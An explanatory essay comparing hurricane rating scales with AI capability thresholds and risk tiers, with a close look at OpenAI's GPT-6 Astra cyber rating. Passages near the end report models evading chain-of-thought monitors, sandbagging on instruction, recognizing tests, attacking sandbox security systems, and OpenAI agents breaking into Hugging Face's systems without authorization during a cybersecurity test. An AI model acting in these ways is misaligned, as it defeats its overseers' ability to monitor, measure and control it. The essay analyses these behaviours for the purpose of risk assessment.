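Opponents of a composite scale mostly agree that the wind category misleads people. James Franklin, who worked at the hurricane center for nearly two decades, told the Press Herald that the scale does nothing well except describe wind. He would present each hazard separately instead of reworking the scale. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in Scientific American's *Hurricane Categories Don’t Capture All of a Storm’s True Dangers* that "it’s impossible to boil the threats of a hurricane down to one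 number."

Franklin was responding to the RealImpact Scale, a rival composite scale that the private forecasting company AccuWeather announced in 2019. It runs from 1 to 5 and combines wind, rain, surge and economic damage. AccuWeather's founder, Joel Myers, would not disclose the formula, but he said Florence would have rated a 4 and Sandy a 5. The severity scale gives Florence a 5 and Sandy a 2 at landfall, so two scales built for the same purpose rank these storms in opposite orders. Later measurements can correct an estimate of maximum sustained wind, which is a physical quantity, but they cannot show which composite rating is right. That depends on how much weight a designer gives each hazard and whether the designer counts what lies in the storm's path.

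Separate ratings avoid that choice and show people what to prepare for. Bloemendaal and colleagues allow for this use and suggest that a forecaster could call Florence a Category 4 for surge and a Category 5 for rain. However, residents have to remember three numbers, and headline writers would be tempted to report only the highest, which is usually the same as the combined category.

### Keeping the wind scale

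Keeping the wind scale unchanged would make it easier to compare new storms with past ones. Georgia Tech's *Storms Are Changing* suggests adding a broader scale while continuing to record the old category. Advocates of the severity scale have also said a new system could complement the center's existing products, according to FOX Weather. But two scales that both use the word "category" could easily confuse people, since Florence would have been both a Category 1 and a Category 5 on the same morning.

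After Florence, Ricky Rood, a professor of meteorology at the University of Michigan, gathered a small group of scientists and communicators to improve the scale. According to the Press Herald, they decided it was too early to propose a new one without knowing more about how emergency managers use the current information. The 2025 experiment tested residents, not emergency managers, so this gap remains.

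Australia has also kept a wind-only scale. The Bureau of Meteorology's *Tropical cyclone categories* warns that a cyclone's category does not indicate the severity of other hazards, and that a Category 1 cyclone can do significant damage through rain and flooding.

The National Hurricane Center's policy is to keep the wind scale but draw attention away from it. Its director, Michael Brennan, told Ebbs and colleagues in 2024 that the center had tried to focus attention on individual hazards, including wind, surge, rain, tornadoes and rip currents. According to ArcaMax's *You're gonna need a bigger number*, he also said the center had no plans for a Category 6, mainly because it was trying not to emphasize the scale. The policy's weakness is that nearly everyone still hears the category. Franklin, who supports the approach, said the center had tried it "maybe not with a great deal of success".

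Collins and her colleagues contacted the National Hurricane Center about adopting their scale but had received no reply by August 2025, according to StateScoop. FOX Weather reports that neither NOAA nor the center is considering a major change to the wind scale. The center's list of changes for the 2026 season, dated March 24, includes no such change. One listed change adds inland wind watches and warnings to the standard forecast map, after two years of trials in which users strongly supported them.

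The campaign continued that June, when Yanez (2026), a Houston television meteorologist, called for an update like the one the tornado scale had received in *Should hurricanes be rated differently?* In WBRZ's *Category 6 possible in proposed new hurricane scale that considers all hazards* (2026), the researchers respond to the center's approach by arguing that people are used to a scale, so it is better to correct the number than to ask them to ignore it.

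## Compute thresholds and capability tiers for AI models

Lawmakers and AI companies also sort AI models into levels, in ways that resemble the hurricane scales. Lawmakers in the European Union and California chose one easily measured quantity, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (training compute). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind assess their models separately for several dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons. Epoch AI, a research group, combines dozens of test results into a single score for general ability. The comparison with hurricane categories is an inference from how the two kinds of scale work and does not appear in any of the laws or company frameworks.

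### Training compute as a first filter

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. For a language model it is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 20 trillion tokens (the word fragments it learns from) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, but about an eighth of the threshold in California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

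| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | more than 10²⁵ operations | more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Other grounds for covering a model | the European Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact | none |
| Duties above the threshold | notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state |
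| Extra duties for large companies | none | with revenue above $500 million: publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, after considering its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. SB 53 does not allow such designations, so a firm that built a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under it.

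California and the EU both use a compute threshold to decide which models' capabilities need a closer look. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to recognize dangerous capabilities. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended this use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They considered compute the best first filter available because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small developers. But they called compute an imperfect proxy for risk and opposed using it alone to choose safeguards. They argued that regulators should use compute to decide which models to test, then use the test results to choose safeguards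 for each model.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds like these will probably fail to reduce risk. Better data, or techniques applied after training, can make a model more capable without adding much to the compute counted toward a threshold. She wanted thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures.

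One of her examples is Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters that outperformed the older Falcon, which had 180 billion. The difference in compute was much smaller than the difference in size, because Llama 3 learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon from 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Llama 3 took roughly a fifth as many operations as Falcon. A fivefold difference is still enough to move a model from well above a threshold to well below it.

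Heim and Koessler could accept most of Hooker's evidence, since they don't want compute to determine safeguards. They disagree with Hooker about how many dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold and never be tested. That number depends largely on how fast developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so that tenfold drop could take from about a year and a half to almost four years.

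Prices have fallen faster. Elliot Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, writes that the price of a given level of performance is dropping faster for AI than it has for any other transformative technology. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the average fall at about 13-fold a year. In its example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would produce a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

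Estimates vary this much because they depend on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another. More recently, in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the general score of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

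These are prices for running a model, so they don't show how much compute went into training it. Cheaper chips, lower profit margins and smaller models trained on the answers of larger ones can all reduce the price. But a threshold on training compute doesn't account for running costs, which themselves affect risk because an attacker who pays less can make more attempts.

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. In California, the Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from 2027 and can recommend changes to the legislature. The original hurricane scale, by contrast, kept its surge ranges from 1972 to 2010.

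Updating the compute threshold will not solve the whole problem, because regulators have reasons to move it in both directions. Raising it would exclude ordinary models that pass it as companies spend more on training, but lowering it would include models that develop dangerous abilities with less compute as training becomes more efficient. Regulators who can only change this one number have to choose between testing many harmless models and missing some dangerous ones.

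### Separate tiers for each danger

OpenAI first published its rules for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework now uses two capability tiers, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Models rated High require safeguards before release, and those rated Critical also require them during development, when only the company's staff can use the model.

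The ratings can differ by area. The table combines OpenAI's ratings for GPT-5.6 Sol with those for its November 2026 models, which *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes from the company's safety documentation.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | below High |
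| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found mixed changes from earlier models in biology, with no distinct jump (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI's cyber ratings, meanwhile, had gone up a tier. A single rating for the whole model would have hidden either the jump in cyber or the lack of one in biology.

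The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also covers models that might undermine human control. The company sets lower warning levels in its tests so that it has time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level.

Anthropic originally modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous germs. Since revising its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it has relied more on regular risk reports. Its August 2026 report covers misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In a risk report, a developer can weigh capability, motive and safeguards together,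 but the report is harder to check than a tier because readers have to judge a long argument instead of comparing a test result with a threshold.

### How GPT-6 Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI classifies a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

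On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. Its immediate steps, listed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), were to restrict the model's access to networks and tools, strengthen the protection of its weights (the files that contain the trained model), monitor its actions throughout training and testing, and pause internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. OpenAI acted before it knew whether Astra was Critical, much as Lee County's chart calls for evacuating Zone A on a 10 percent chance of 6 feet of water.

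The final rating came on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen material from the test during training, so the company built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

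These results fit the first part of the definition, but OpenAI still had to use judgment. The definition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number, and the expert tests involve only one browser and one operating system. A forecaster who has settled on a wind speed of 137 knots needs no further judgment to assign a category. But OpenAI defines its tier by the dangerous ability itself, which makes the tier closer to a surge warning than to a hurricane category.

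OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with limits on its advanced hacking abilities. At first only a small group of testers could use them, and the company planned to widen access for defenders later. It also trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

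The remaining 8.5 percent matters because an attacker can try again. If each of ten independent attempts had that chance of success, at least one would succeed 59 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defenses, including software that screens requests and flags suspicious accounts. Still, the calculation shows why the company cannot rely on refusals alone.

### What the British test added

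On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test relevant to the second part of OpenAI's definition. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and reviewed its security design. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find its own.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute considers this result support for the Critical rating of both Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the runs are independent, the model's success rate on the test network is at least 78 percent, with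 95 percent confidence.

The test conditions favored the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. The institute had also turned off the safeguards against misuse. The result therefore measures what the models can do without safeguards or active defenders, which is what a capability tier is supposed to measure. It does not show how often a member of the public could use the released version to break into a defended company. The quickest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

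The test is also independent evidence, because AISI does not sell models and published its result three months after OpenAI chose the rating. But it covers only one network, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, found more mixed results with challenges on real software and hardware. The table gives the success rates from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
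|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra improved a lot at the first three levels, but its success depends heavily on the test. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy and failed every Elite challenge. It also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Small numbers of challenges could explain these reversals, or challenges that people find harder may not always be harder for a model. If so, evaluators cannot assume that a model that fails at one level will fail at the next.

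GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have the Critical rating, though OpenAI considers the newer model more capable at cyber tasks. Critical is the top tier, so like Category 5 it has no upper limit. A test network also can't be used to measure further progress once a model breaks into it every time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI research skills are similarly getting harder to measure as models improve.

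OpenAI's safeguards also apply only to its own models. On cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, scores about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by about April 2027. AISI cautioned in an earlier report that it could not predict from its measurements of the gap whether open-weight models would repeat the most recent jumps. But an open-weight model called GLM 5.3 has already built attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

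### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score. Models are rarely tested on all the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses the overlaps to work out how hard each benchmark is relative to the others. A model gets a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks. This method also lets Epoch compare new models with old ones after a benchmark has become too easy to tell them apart.

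The method assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A model's index value is the capability that best fits all of its results. Epoch AI calls the value on its own "an abstract number" and provides charts that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

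Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 on the index and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. How much a four-point difference matters depends on the task. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, the formula gives expected scores of 35 percent for a model at 162 and 55 percent for one at 166. With a slope of 1, it gives 5 percent and 73 percent. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

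A long attack can produce such a jump because every step has to work. If an attack takes 20 independent steps and a model succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time, it completes the whole attack about 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to 82 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models can go back and try another route. Still, a steady improvement in general skill can cause a sudden change in what a model can finish.

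The case for a single score depends on how closely benchmarks agree. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between those in different subject areas and 0.79 between those in the same area. A high score in one subject is therefore decent evidence of ability in another. If a danger had a correlation of 0.68 with general ability, the same calculation as for wind and water shows that an alert for the top tenth of general scores would miss a little over half of the most dangerous tenth of models.

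Agreement may also be weaker among the best models, where differences in general ability are small. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Anyone using the general index to decide which of the two needed a closer check of its coding abilities would have chosen the wrong one.

Scores on the index also change when Epoch updates its calculation or adds results. Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, two points higher than in Lee's comparison. Barry explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch has switched since the index's early versions to a statistical method that gives better estimates of uncertainty, but it is unclear whether this caused the two-point difference. Two points is half the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6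 Astra, so a revision to the index could trigger a safeguard tied to a fixed score.

Epoch designed the index to compare general ability, and it does that better than training compute because it uses what models achieve. Its weakness as a danger rating is that it fits one number to all the results, so average results elsewhere can hide strong hacking skills. The proposed hurricane severity scale avoids this problem because its rating can never fall below that of the worst hazard. Separate labels for each danger would preserve the information that the index's single number hides.

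### Capability is only part of the risk

A model that can break into a network will do so only if someone directs it to, or if it pursues the attack on its own, and if the safeguards fail. For one kind of attack, a simplified calculation is:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that safeguards fail × chance that the attack works

A capability tier measures only the last factor. On a network like Zero Energy, that factor was close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other two hardly mattered. For the Astra models it is close to one, at least without active defenders, so the risk depends on who tries and how well the safeguards hold.

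METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar distinction in October 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave much less credit to safeguards or training meant to give the models good aims. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

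If METR is right, the reassurance will weaken as the models improve, even if the safeguards and training stay as good. An assessment can also reach a correct conclusion for poor reasons. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

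SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how risk can change while capability stays the same. SecureBio received several versions of the same trained model with different safeguards. An early version without the separate software that screens for biological dangers rarely refused to help evade the screening of DNA orders, which is meant to stop people from buying dangerous sequences. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout.

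OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra is too weak to do serious cyber damage, so its safety case depends on safeguards, some of which have become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at this in some tests, according to Mowshowitz. Both Astra models are rated Critical, so the rating doesn't reflect this change.

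### Where the comparison with hurricanes fails

Unlike a hurricane, an AI developer can respond to the threshold it is measured against. A company that wants to avoid the duties in SB 53 can plan a training run just below 10²⁶ operations, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. Developers can also train on questions that resemble a benchmark, which raises a model's score more than its ability. This can happen unintentionally, and OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen part of ExploitBench.

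Models may also respond to being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing that it was being tested. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it was able to do so without the monitors catching it. A model that did this without being told to would get too low a rating. The Astra models reached the top tier for hacking, so there is no sign that they hid their skills in that area.

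Tests of good behavior are more vulnerable. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra's result could reflect better aims, but a model that recognizes a trap may avoid it for that reason alone. OpenAI's system card warns that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

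Developers also often rate their own models. The National Hurricane Center doesn't make money from the hurricanes it rates, while OpenAI chose Astra's rating and decided that its safeguards were good enough to sell the model. In this case, OpenAI chose the stricter rating, though it was less convenient, and delayed parts of its own work. But outsiders often depend on a developer for access. SecureBio needed special versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to test it without safeguards, and received them only three weeks before the release.

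Nobody has a physical model that converts an AI score into an amount of harm and has been tested against past cases, as SLOSH was. An evaluator who knows that an AI model always breaks into a simulated network still has to guess how many attackers would use it, which companies they would target and how well defenders would respond. It is also unclear whether a given rise in the Epoch index adds the same amount of danger at every point on the scale.

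There are also few AI disasters to learn from. Researchers could compare wind and pressure as predictors of damage across 165 hurricane landfalls. One of the main cases of AI models acting without authorization happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. A single case like this can expose a weakness but is too little evidence for deciding where the line between High and Critical should be.

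In some respects, AI evaluators have an easier job than forecasters. They can test the same model on the same network a dozen times, or change only the safeguards, while forecasters can't rerun Katrina with a different eyewall. A developer can also respond to a bad rating by withholding the model until the defenses are ready, as OpenAI did with parts of Astra's release, but neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the weights once they are public.
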